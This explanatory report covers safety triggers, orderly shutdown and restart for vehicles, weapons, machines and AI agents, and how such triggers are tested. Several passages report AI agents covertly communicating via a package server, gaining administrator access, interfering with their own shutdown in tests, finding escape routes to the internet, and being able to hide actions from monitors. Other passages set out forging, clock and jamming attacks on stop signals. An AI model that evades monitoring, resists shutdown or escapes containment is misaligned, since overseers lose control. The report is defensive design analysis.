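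Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and acknowledged that cities should not have to rely on first responders to move its cars, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. In May it sent California's Public Utilities Commission further information on rider safety during operational disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

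Reducing confirmation requests should mean fewer stopped cars, but it also removes a check that Waymo introduced out of caution. Waymo did not say in its announcement how often remote workers had corrected a car's choice, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the company gave up to keep traffic moving.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

A software agent has no momentum, so stopping its program may take only seconds, but its effects on other systems can last much longer. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company may have paid for goods but not yet arranged delivery, while three sub-agents it started are comparing shipping prices. If an operator simply ends the agent's program at that point, the goods are paid for with no delivery arranged, and the sub-agents may keep running.

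| Left behind | What can go wrong | What an orderly stop does |
|---|---|---|
| A half-finished transaction | The company has paid, but nothing will arrive | Completes or reverses it |
| Running sub-agents | They keep working and spending money | Blocks new ones, then ends those that exist |
| Live credentials | Any program with a copy can use them until they expire | Revokes them with the issuer |
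| Scheduled jobs and queued messages | They take effect after the agent has gone | Cancels them and lists those already sent |

An orderly stop should first prevent the agent from starting new sub-agents, because otherwise they can multiply while the operator is ending them. If each agent starts three others, three generations of sub-agents total 39, and ending only the original agent leaves them all running. The stop should therefore apply to everything with the same task number.

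Revoking credentials at once limits further damage, but the agent may need those credentials to reverse what it has done. With a separate clean-up program to reverse the agent's actions, the operator can revoke the agent's credentials immediately. The program has its own narrow permissions, so it can cancel an order or issue a refund, for instance, but can't make a new purchase.

A single database can usually undo an unfinished transaction automatically, but no database covers a bank, a supplier and a courier together. The agent's software should therefore record how to reverse each step before taking it, so that the clean-up program can work backwards through these records. The program should then report to a person what it reversed, what it couldn't, and who may be affected.

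Some actions cannot be reversed, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. For an agent, these are the unrecoverable states in the switching condition, so a monitor has to intervene before the agent takes them. Delaying the action makes this easier. OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job, but if a payment service holds each payment for two minutes, a stop that begins promptly can still cancel it. Keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days makes most deletions reversible.

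An agent that has reached an ordinary time limit can often wrap up its own work, since it knows the task best. It should not do so after triggering an alarm about its behaviour, because its judgment may be faulty, just as the Cruise car should not have relied on its own picture of the scene.

### Staged withdrawal or a full stop

An operator can also withdraw an agent's permissions in stages. The agent might first lose the power to make payments and delete files, then the power to change anything, and then access to outside systems. It stops running only at the last stage. This corresponds to fail-degraded operation and makes a false alarm much less disruptive, because the agent can continue research or drafting while a person investigates.

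The stages should come in a fixed order, because a sequence of four stages is far easier to check than every combination of permissions. If an operator can switch ten permissions on or off separately, there are 1,024 combinations, and the agent may behave unpredictably in some that nobody has tried. Each stage also needs a time limit, so that an agent doesn't stay in a reduced mode indefinitely because nobody has looked at the alert.

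A partial withdrawal may leave an agent with more power than the operator realises. An agent that can only read files and open web pages can still leak data by putting it in the web addresses it requests. If an operator had cut off only the obvious ways for OpenAI's agents to communicate in July, the agents could still have used their improvised message board.

Staged withdrawal suits cases where the evidence is weak or the fault affects a known function, such as a payment tool that returns errors. A full stop is better when an agent has crossed a security boundary, since the operator no longer knows what it can do. The operator can pause the agent's program and keep a copy of its memory, which preserves the evidence and some of the work. While the agent is paused, locks expire, prices change and other people edit the same files, so the clean-up program should still settle any open transactions.

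## Restart, override and interference with the trigger

After a system has stopped safely, a person or an automatic rule must determine when it may restart. If the system restarts as soon as the stopping condition clears, it switches on and off repeatedly when it is near the threshold. A robot may then brake and accelerate every few seconds, and an agent may keep losing its permissions mid-transaction.

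### Why a single threshold flickers

Suppose a monitor gives a robot's obstacle detector a health score once a second, and the robot runs only while the score is at least 70. If the true score is exactly 70, random noise gives each reading an even chance of falling below the threshold. The robot therefore starts or stops about 1,800 times an hour, although the detector's condition hasn't changed.

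*Hysteresis* prevents most of this flicker by setting a stricter threshold for switching back on, such as 76. A *minimum healthy period* instead requires sustained good readings, such as ten in a row. A *latch* keeps the robot off until someone deliberately resets it.

| Restart rule | Starts and stops per hour at a true score of 70 | Average wait after the detector recovers to 80 |
|---|---|---|
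| One reading of 70 or more | 1,800 | 1 second |
| One reading above 76 | 10 | 1 second |
| Ten readings in a row of 70 or more | 3.5 | 10 seconds |
| Ten readings in a row above 76 | None in practice | 11 seconds |
| Latch | None | Until someone resets it |

If the noise is independent and the true score is 70, a reading above 76 occurs about once every 741 seconds, and a run of ten good readings takes about 2,046 seconds on average. A one-second spike of 10 points will probably exceed the threshold of 76, but it cannot produce ten good readings in a row. A disturbance that raises the readings by 4 points for 15 seconds will probably satisfy either rule used alone. Requiring ten readings in a row above 76 prevents a restart in both cases. A latch is better when the monitor cannot detect whether the cause has gone, as after a collision.

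The waiting time can greatly reduce performance. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a simple backup controller takes over from a learned one when a delivery robot is about to stray too far from its path. The backup then keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it needed in simulations to bring the robot steadily back to within 10 centimetres of the path.

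On a simulated track with sharp corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 metres per second but strayed up to 1.4 metres, beyond the 1-metre limit. With the backup available, the robot stayed within 0.71 metres but averaged only 0.49 metres per second, the same as the backup alone. At the backup's top speed, the robot travels about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, most of the length of one side of the track (7.5 or 10 metres). On a smoothly curved track, having the backup available barely slowed the robot.

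The restart threshold can also depend on how fast conditions are changing. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a rule that returns control only when the safety margin would last a set number of time steps at its current rate of change. If the margin must last two seconds and is changing by 0.5 metres per second, it must be at least 1 metre.

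In that design the restart rule does not affect safety, because the condition for switching to the backup still applies at every step. An early restart only causes another switch. The restart rule does affect safety for a weapon, which can do irreversible harm if it is mistakenly permitted to operate for even a moment.

### Oktenli's proposal for weapons

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this problem in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, loses its radio link and satellite navigation while smoke obscures its sensors. It correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or a target track steadies for a few seconds. If one good reading is enough, the munition immediately regains full permission to attack.

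Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permission immediately when a mandatory condition fails, but regain it slowly. Depending on the mission, regaining it could require sustained good evidence, confirmation from independent sources, fresh operator input, or some combination of these. He sets no universal number, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. He considers the proposal compatible with Directive 3000.09, which already requires a weapon to end an engagement or seek operator input when it cannot stay within its limits.

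The restored permission would also depend on the evidence that justified it, and would end when that evidence changed instead of at a set time. A change in the target track, navigation data, software model or policy before the weapon fires would cancel it. Oktenli also lists the sensor frame among these conditions, but designers could not apply this literally, because a camera taking ten frames a second would cancel the permission every tenth of a second. They would have to define how much the scene may change before the weapon needs new permission.

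Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy could jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon may not attack. He replies that leaving the weapon with full permission would not defeat the jamming and would let it attack on poor evidence. He recommends that designers give it a degraded mode in which it can still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a designated area. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

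This reply justifies withdrawing permission, but it doesn't remove the sanctuary, because a convoy is still safe from a munition that can follow it but not attack it. The exception for some targets helps only if the sensors are independent, and smoke can blind a camera and a laser rangefinder at the same time.

Slow recovery can even make the sanctuary easier to maintain. Suppose half a second of jamming withdraws permission, and the weapon needs 30 seconds of clean evidence to regain it. A jammer that transmits for half a second every 30 seconds can then prevent every attack while staying silent more than 98% of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He discusses it as a way to manipulate a weapon that recovers too quickly, but it can also keep a slowly recovering weapon disabled.

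For a munition near civilians, that is probably acceptable, since a commander may be able to use another weapon or wait. It is much harder to accept for a missile defence system, where a false stop can let a missile through. Such a system needs either a short recovery period or sensors that the enemy cannot easily disturb. Oktenli reports no tests of a recovery rule, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

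### Who may reset the system

A system can reset itself if its monitor can detect that the cause has gone and if a mistaken restart would do little harm. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 lets a machine in automatic mode restart after a stoppage without human intervention, provided this creates no hazardous situation. Frequent restarts suggest a fault that the monitor cannot identify, so a designer might allow three an hour and latch the system off at the fourth stop.

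The regulation has a stricter rule for emergency stops. The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a separate action. A worker who releases the button on a press therefore does not set it moving while a colleague's hands are inside.

The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, also requires a manual reset that doesn't restart the machine, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that a person must reset the stop at the device that initiated it, even if the plant has a central control room. This is presumably because someone at the device can see whether the danger has gone. For stops triggered by other safeguards, a clause quoted in the forum post *5.2.2 Manual reset function* allows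 a manual reset only if all safety functions and safeguards work. An operator can still keep the machine off when they do.

Operators don't always know enough to make the decision, and they often want the work to continue. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, a user who doesn't understand the command that caused the alarm may approve the command just to get the task finished.

OpenAI's own restart after the Hugging Face attack in July was more thorough. OpenAI had paused research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then separately reviewed each workload, such as a training run or an evaluation. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

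In August, OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Many of these workloads were still paused on 18 August, and the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments. It restarted a large training run on 28 August but kept some smaller ones on hold.

These restarts depended on security conditions instead of a fixed date, much as a machine's reset depends on working safeguards. Reviewing each workload separately limits the harm from one wrong decision, but it can miss a weakness in something the workloads share, such as the package server that the agents had used as a message board. The shared services therefore need their own review before any workload that uses them resumes.

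OpenAI set the conditions, judged whether it had met them and bore the losses from waiting. The same was true after the September breach, when it paused training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found routes to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. These tests are better evidence than a review of the plans, but OpenAI still decided when it had enough evidence to resume.

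Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further vulnerabilities in a separate pilot review. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. The article gives no indication that they could have delayed the restart. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had that power over Cruise, which could not return its driverless cars to the state's roads until the department reinstated its permits.

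An independent authority gains nothing from an early restart, but it needs access and expertise, and it may keep a system off too long because it doesn't suffer the losses from downtime. Its approval makes most sense after a serious breach, when the operator's judgement or safeguards have failed. Requiring it after every lost radio message would be impractical.

### Extending and bypassing the trigger

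Each false stop gives the people who run a system a reason to weaken its trigger. They may do this in steps too small to seem dangerous. If an engineer raises a threshold by 5% after each nuisance alarm, five increases take it from 4.3 standard deviations to about 5.5. The two-standard-deviation fault in the earlier example then takes more than five minutes to detect instead of 8.5 seconds.

If a supervisor grants an agent ten more minutes whenever it asks, the agent has no real deadline. A cap on the total extension prevents this, as does requiring someone outside the project to approve any extension after the first.

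Sometimes a developer turns off a trigger. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Uber told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, that it kept emergency braking off while the car was under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour. It had also programmed its software to wait one second after detecting an emergency, because it was concerned about false alarms.

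The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, held back braking for one second and then alerted the operator, who had been looking at a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If braking had been triggered as soon as the software recognised the emergency, the car would have hit her at about 20 miles per hour, assuming the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed it at 7 m/s². Uber later removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking active in its test cars.

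False alarms were a real problem for Uber, since they can trigger sudden braking and cause a rear-end collision. Its mistake was to remove the protection without an adequate replacement. An operator who has to watch a mostly competent system for hours is a weak substitute, especially when the system gives almost no warning.

The EU's EUR-Lex text offers a better model for work that requires someone to disable a protective device, such as adjusting a machine with its guard open. The machine must then block its other operating modes and run hazardous functions only while someone holds down a control, and only in reduced-risk conditions. It must also prevent anyone from starting those functions by triggering a sensor. For a test car, the equivalent might be a much lower speed and a second operator. A bypass should also have its own time limit, so that it does not stay in place after the adjustment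 or test ends.

The regulation also prohibits changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, whether an operator or the machine makes them while it is learning. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and the machine must record evidence of changes to its software. These records make it easier to discover that safeguards are being gradually weakened, provided that someone other than the person under pressure to weaken them reads the records.

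### Forged signals, altered clocks and jamming

If a system has a renewable timer, an attacker can forge the renewal signal to keep the system running after its supervisor has tried to stop it. Authentication makes forgery much harder, because each genuine signal carries a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate. An attacker could still record a genuine signal and send it again. The receiver can reject such copies by requiring each signal to include a higher number than the last or a response to a fresh challenge, as in the chip licences.

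Someone who controls a system's clock can also extend its time limit. Setting the clock back an hour gives the system an extra hour, and slowing the clock by 10% extends a 24-hour limit to about 26.7 hours. A counter that cannot run backwards prevents the first attack. Separate hardware with its own clock makes the second harder, and comparing two clocks can reveal that one is running slowly. The system should not be able to run when the counter has no power, because otherwise an attacker could stop the count by cutting the counter's power.

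Authentication does not prevent jamming, since a jammer only has to drown out the genuine signal. An attacker can use one to stop a robot that halts when it loses its signal, or to block the stop command to a robot that runs until it receives one. Designers therefore have to decide which outcome would do less harm. A warehouse robot should usually stop, while a drone over a crowd may be safer flying on to a landing site. A second communication link makes both attacks harder, unless the same jammer can block it too.

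If a system that relies on two links stops when either one fails, an attacker can force a stop by jamming just one. If it continues while either link works, the attacker has to jam both, but someone who can forge one signal can keep it running. An onboard time limit that neither link can extend caps how long the forgery can work.

### Keeping the trigger outside the AI system

In controlled tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. A trigger for such a system should work without the system's cooperation, by acting on something outside its control, such as its power supply, its network connection or the service that accepts its credentials. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, acts through the software that runs the model. If an agent has to receive a stop message and end its own program, a failure of the agent can also disable the stop.

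The agent should not be able to change the threshold, reset the timer, edit the logs or approve its own restart. Taking away its password for the shutdown service is not enough if the agent can still obtain administrator access, as agents did on OpenAI's package server in June. Separate hardware offers stronger protection, but only if its maintenance connection does not give the agent another way in.

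The evidence that activates the trigger should be independent too. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A trigger that waits for an alarm would not respond to actions that never reach the monitor. One defence is for the network to count the agent's requests separately. If the network has passed on 1,000 requests and the monitor has received records of only 700, the system should stop the agent even if nothing in those 700 looks suspicious.

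A second AI model can examine the requests, but it may share the first model's blind spots, and text from the agent may mislead it. A hardware timer that cuts the agent's network connection after eight hours avoids these problems because it doesn't interpret the agent's behaviour. The timer may interrupt a task that is running normally or allow several hours of harm, so it works best as a backup to a faster monitor.

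## Testing that the trigger works

A backup timer may go for years without firing. If it breaks during that time, the system keeps running as usual, so nobody notices until the timer fails to stop it. A false stop does show that at least part of the trigger still works.

Engineers measure the risk by the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the trigger is broken at the moment the system needs it. Let λ be the rate of failures that stay hidden until the next test, and *T* the time between tests. The chance of a hidden failure in one interval is about λ*T*. On average it occurs halfway through, so the trigger stays broken for the remaining *T*/2. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore

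λ*T* × (*T*/2) / *T* = λ*T*/2.

The table uses a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one hidden failure in 11 years.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Probability just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 year | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| 10 years | 33% | 58% |

The formula works only while λ*T* is small. The last two rows use the exact average, 1 − (1 − exp(−λ*T*))/λ*T*.

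Frequent tests help only with the parts they exercise. Suppose a weekly test of an emergency brake checks the electronics but never moves the brake, and one hidden failure in ten is in the brake itself. Over ten years, those failures alone create an average probability of about 4% that the brake won't work when needed, however often engineers repeat the test.

Testing can also leave the system unprotected during the test. If each test takes the trigger out of service for six minutes, testing every 100 hours adds unprotected time equal to 0.1% of the total, twice the 0.05% in the table. For a test of length *d*, the combined unprotected time is lowest when the interval between tests is √(2*d*/λ), which is about 141 hours here. Testing while the machine is parked avoids this trade-off.

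### How many trials are enough

Nobody can test a mine's self-destruct device and then use the same mine. Manufacturers have to destroy a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If each device works with probability *R*, the chance that *n* devices all work is *R*ⁿ. To show a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, the sample must be so large that a less reliable device would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. That requires

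*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

trials without a failure, rounded up.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The limits for scattered mines in Amended Protocol II correspond to the first and last rows. A manufacturer would need to test 29 mines to show that at least 90% self-destruct within 30 days. Showing that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days would take 2,995 mines, each left for 120 days. Showing that the back-up alone works at least 99% of the time would take 299 mines, but this test would miss cases where the landing breaks both mechanisms.

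A good design can easily fail such a test. A design with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 74%. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to test under favourable conditions.

### The M85 bomblet

The M85 is a small bomb, or bomblet. An artillery shell scatters 49 of them over its target. Each should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct device should detonate it after a delay. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the bomblet's test results with what it left on the ground in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. Many states that held the bomblet claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%.

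Israel had not released data on where it fired the shells or how many, so King and colleagues used evidence from the strike sites. They confirmed M85s at 19 sites and analysed six in detail, four of them after a trained team had searched both the surface and the soil beneath. At each site they estimated the number of shells from empty casings, craters and other debris, then compared it with the number of unexploded bomblets. They left out shells that had not opened properly, including three at one site that accounted for 43 unexploded bomblets.

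At three sites, the failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The evidence at the other three was not enough for an exact figure, but the rate was clearly well above 1%. At one of them, at least 20 unexploded bomblets lay in an area 50 metres square. With a 1% failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to hit the same spot to leave that many.

Debris can show how many shells hit a single site, so a failure rate can be estimated there without Israel's firing data. Some critics argued that no rate could be calculated without that data, but this is true only of an average for the whole war, which the study did not attempt. Selection is a more serious problem, because clearance teams had reported only sites with unexploded bomblets. If the true rate were 1% and failures were independent, about 61% of shells would leave no unexploded bomblets. The rest would leave an average of 1.26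 each, an apparent failure rate of 2.6%. Selection could therefore explain an apparent rate modestly above 1%, but probably not one of 10%. The Mines Advisory Group, a clearance organisation, estimated 1.5% to 3% at another site but expected a fuller search to find more unexploded bomblets.

Switzerland claimed that technical changes set its version of the bomblet apart. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure, such as damage as the bomblets left the shell and collisions between them.

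The manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. This includes only bomblets that armed, or became ready to explode, but then didn't explode. In Lebanon, about half of the unexploded M85s that the researchers analysed had armed, which implies a hazardous dud rate of about 5%. Leaving out the unarmed ones is also hard to justify, because 18 of 93 exploded when Norwegian researchers put them through a cement mixer for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling.

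### Why the M85 tests misled

An annex to *M85* reports that Norway held 53,000 cluster shells and was satisfied for many years that their failure rate was below 1%. In a 2006 trial, Norwegian testers fired 9,408 M85 bomblets, and 104 (1.11%) failed to explode. Nearly all the others exploded when they hit the hard gravel of the test range, so their self-destruct devices were never needed.

The self-destruct devices detonated 26 bomblets that had armed but not exploded on impact, and failed to detonate nine. The other 95 unexploded bomblets had never armed, so their devices could not have worked. The trial therefore tested only 35 devices, and nine of them (26%) failed. With so few tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. When testing a trigger, *n* in the formula is the number of times the trigger had to act, which can be far smaller than the number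 of devices in the test.

On soft or overgrown ground, more bomblets would fail to explode on impact, so more would depend on the device. Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the range in 1999 and found no effect, but in Lebanon many bomblets caught in olive trees. The Norwegian guns also could not fire the strongest propellant charge that some other armies use. A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which increases failures. The failure rate at the strongest charge in the 2006 trial was 1.47%, compared with the published average of 1.11%.

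The Lebanese figures measure failures of the whole bomblet, so they do not show how often the self-destruct device worked when it was needed. The M85 left fewer unexploded bomblets than older American types without such a device, but King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to the device and how much to age, storage or manufacture.

Norwegian People's Aid, the humanitarian organisation that published the study, later recounted that states agreed a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 with no exemption for those with self-destruct devices. Its *Notice of Re Release* rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Evidence from one design in one war cannot rule out that rate for every design, but it shows that a test of thousands of weapons can leave the trigger almost untested.

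### Fault injection

Testers can check a trigger by causing the failure it is meant to detect, a method called *fault injection*. They disconnect a sensor, freeze its output or delay its messages, then record whether the trigger fires and how long it takes. They can repeat this hundreds of times without waiting for a natural fault.

The result of a test depends on where the tester injects the fault. Some drone receivers keep repeating the last stick position when they lose the transmitter's signal. If the tester unplugs such a receiver, its messages stop and the drone starts its lost-link procedure. If the tester switches off the transmitter instead, the messages continue and the drone flies on, a flaw that unplugging the receiver doesn't reveal.

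If testers draw 299 faults at random from a list and the trigger responds correctly to all of them, they can claim with 95% confidence that it handles at least 99% of the faults on the list. That claim does not cover faults missing from the list. A correct response to a sudden sensor disconnection is also little evidence that the trigger would respond to a sensor that slowly becomes less accurate.

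Fault injection can also check the testing tools. Schmid and colleagues put errors into their model of BMW's driving system to confirm that their checking software would find them.

### Testing long timers

If software reads the time from a counter, testers can set the counter just short of the limit and watch what happens. They could have found the Boeing 787's counter overflow in minutes this way. Setting the Patriot's clock to 100 hours would have produced its full timing error immediately.

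Setting the counter forward skips the effects that build up over a long run. A program that runs out of memory after three weeks will behave normally in a test that lasts a minute. Running a simulation at 100 times normal speed covers 30 days in about seven hours and may reveal such a fault. It cannot show hardware wear or drift in the real clock, so testers have to measure those separately. Once testing ends, they also need to remove or lock the control that sets the clock.

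When a mine's battery acts as the timer, testers can heat it to make it run down faster. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions double in speed with every rise of 10 degrees Celsius. A battery at 60 degrees would then age 16 times as fast as one at 20, so a test could reproduce 120 days of aging in 7.5 days. But if the true factor is 2.2 instead of 2, a battery that goes flat after 7.5 days at 60 degrees would last 176 days at 20, well beyond the protocol's 120-day limit. It would last even longer in colder ground.

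### Checking the switching logic

Some faults occur only when two events happen in a particular order, which testers may never produce. *Model checking* searches for these faults systematically. An engineer describes the switching logic as a set of states and the permitted steps between them, and software explores the possible sequences to see whether any breaks a safety rule.

Luckcuck (2021), in *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP*, applied this to MASCOT, a system of robot arms for repairs inside the JET fusion reactor in Britain. An operator moves one pair of arms, and a second pair inside the reactor copies the movements. A planned upgrade would let the pair in the reactor do some repetitive work on its own. The operator's pair would then copy those movements and could hit the operator, so the design sets the speed limit in autonomous mode at half the hands-on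 limit.

Two parts of the safety system have to cooperate. A speed monitor starts a protective stop if the arms exceed the limit for the current mode. A mode monitor switches to hands-on mode when the operator presses a foot pedal. Luckcuck translated the written design into a model with 321 states and found that the following sequence was possible:

1. The arms are in autonomous mode, and the speed monitor registers an unsafe speed.
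2. Before the system enters its safe state, the operator presses the pedal.
3. The mode monitor starts switching to hands-on mode, which has the higher speed limit.
4. In the model, each monitor now waits for the other to follow it, and both get stuck.

MASCOT's engineers confirmed that this behaviour was wrong. Luckcuck then changed the model so that the speed monitor takes precedence. To find the same fault on the real arms, a tester would have had to press the pedal in the brief gap between the speed reading and the stop.

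Luckcuck checked a hand-built model of a system that did not yet exist, so the check could not show whether the speed sensors would work or whether programmers would implement the design correctly. The model also reduced the speeds of several joints to a single value. The same model can also be used to check a recorded log for violations, which took about 0.15 seconds for 193 events. Checking those events as they arrived took 6.8 seconds, too slow for live monitoring, because the software rechecked the whole sequence after each one.

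Schmid and colleagues checked a larger system, BMW's logic for switching between two driving channels. They covered 48 single failures and all 2,256 ordered pairs of different failures, and checking the pairs took seven days of computing. They found one case in which the logic activated two operating modes at once when a communication link recovered at a particular moment. The model left out combinations of three or more failures and simplified the timing of messages, so real hardware could still behave differently.

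### Degrading the inputs step by step

Model checking works poorly for neural networks because their behaviour can't be reduced to a few hundred states. Testers can instead degrade a network's inputs in small steps, for instance by adding fog to camera images, and measure how often the network fails and how often the trigger fires at each step. The table gives an invented example for a car that can miss at most 5% of pedestrians under its safety argument.

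| Visibility | Pedestrians missed | Runs in which the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 1% | 1% |
| 100 metres | 4% | 8% |
| 50 metres | 15% | 35% |
| 25 metres | 60% | 99% |

The dangerous condition is 50 metres, where the network already misses three times as many pedestrians as the safety argument allows, but the trigger fires in only about a third of the runs. A test that compared only clear weather with the thickest fog would not have revealed this gap. The runway image monitor that Dario and colleagues tested had a similar gap at a medium level of blur.

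Testers should also reverse the steps to see when the system restarts. Burak Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute suggests plotting a weapon's permissions throughout a simulated attack on its sensors. The plot would show whether the weapon loses permission at the stated threshold and whether it regains it too early. Testers could also use short pulses of interference to see whether the weapon repeatedly loses and regains permission.

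Artificial fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect a neural network's output, so the developer still needs to confirm a good result on the road. Testing one kind of degradation at a time also misses combinations, such as fog with a dirty lens. Because retraining can change how a network responds to poor images, the developer has to repeat the tests for each new version.

### Full drills

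A full drill runs the sequence from detection to safe state with the real brakes, valves or credentials. Testing each part separately can miss a broken connection between the parts. In OpenAI's September breach, the monitoring worked but the automatic shutdown did not, so a test of the monitor alone would have passed.

To test an agent's shutdown, an operator could give a harmless agent real credentials with narrow permissions, let it start several sub-agents and have it schedule a job for the following hour. After setting off the trigger, the operator would try every credential, look for sub-agents still running and wait to see whether the scheduled job started. The measured shutdown time should run until the credentials, sub-agents and scheduled job have all stopped working, which may be long after the original program ends.

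Drills are expensive, so companies usually run too few to establish high reliability. A company that runs one a month needs 29 months without a failure to show 90% reliability at 95% confidence. If it changes the shutdown software in that time, the earlier drills may no longer count. It needs 59 independent drills to be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops take no longer than the slowest drill.

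Staff who know about a drill in advance may respond faster than they would to an unexpected incident at night. Surprise drills reduce this problem, but they may interrupt useful work. A harmless test agent won't resist, so shutting it down is weak evidence that the trigger would stop an agent that has stolen credentials or hidden its sub-agents. Testers could have a second team simulate such an agent in an environment where a failed stop can do no damage.

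### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational and live-fire testing of military AI. Testers must combine live systems with simulation to explore failures and see how well a degraded system performs, without creating real danger. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs designed to deceive it. Test organisations must also withhold some test data from the developers and include examples unlike the training data.

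The manual requires testers to support the monitoring of systems in service, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. It does not set a minimum reliability, a maximum stopping time or a number of trials for these mechanisms. A test team could follow the manual and still repeat the Norwegian mistake of testing thousands of weapons but very few triggers. Oktenli points out that the department has not adopted a standard measurement of a weapon's permissions over time, which would help to reveal such a gap.

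The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore doesn't cover agents built on language models, although their responses to a stop are among the hardest to predict. The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing of autonomous systems during development, recommends run-time assurance, continuous testing and adversarial testing.

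### Calls for verified shutdown of AI models

California's November 2026 recommendations would require AI companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, according to Random Lengths News. Companies would also undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. Two recently signed laws already provide some of the institutions the state would need. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

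"Verified" could mean anything from reading a company's plan to shutting down a model while an auditor watches. Reading the plan would not have revealed the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September. A useful requirement would specify how many drills a company must run, how many must be unannounced and how long a shutdown may take. It would also have the auditor choose when the drills happen and check afterwards that credentials and sub-agents no longer work.

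OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room had no published independent tests to support it when CIOL reported on it, but an auditor could check it. The escape tests that OpenAI ran before it resumed training covered containment, not shutdown. For the figure to be meaningful to outsiders, OpenAI would need to publish the number of drills, the slowest time and every failure, including drills in which the model stopped but something it had started kept running.
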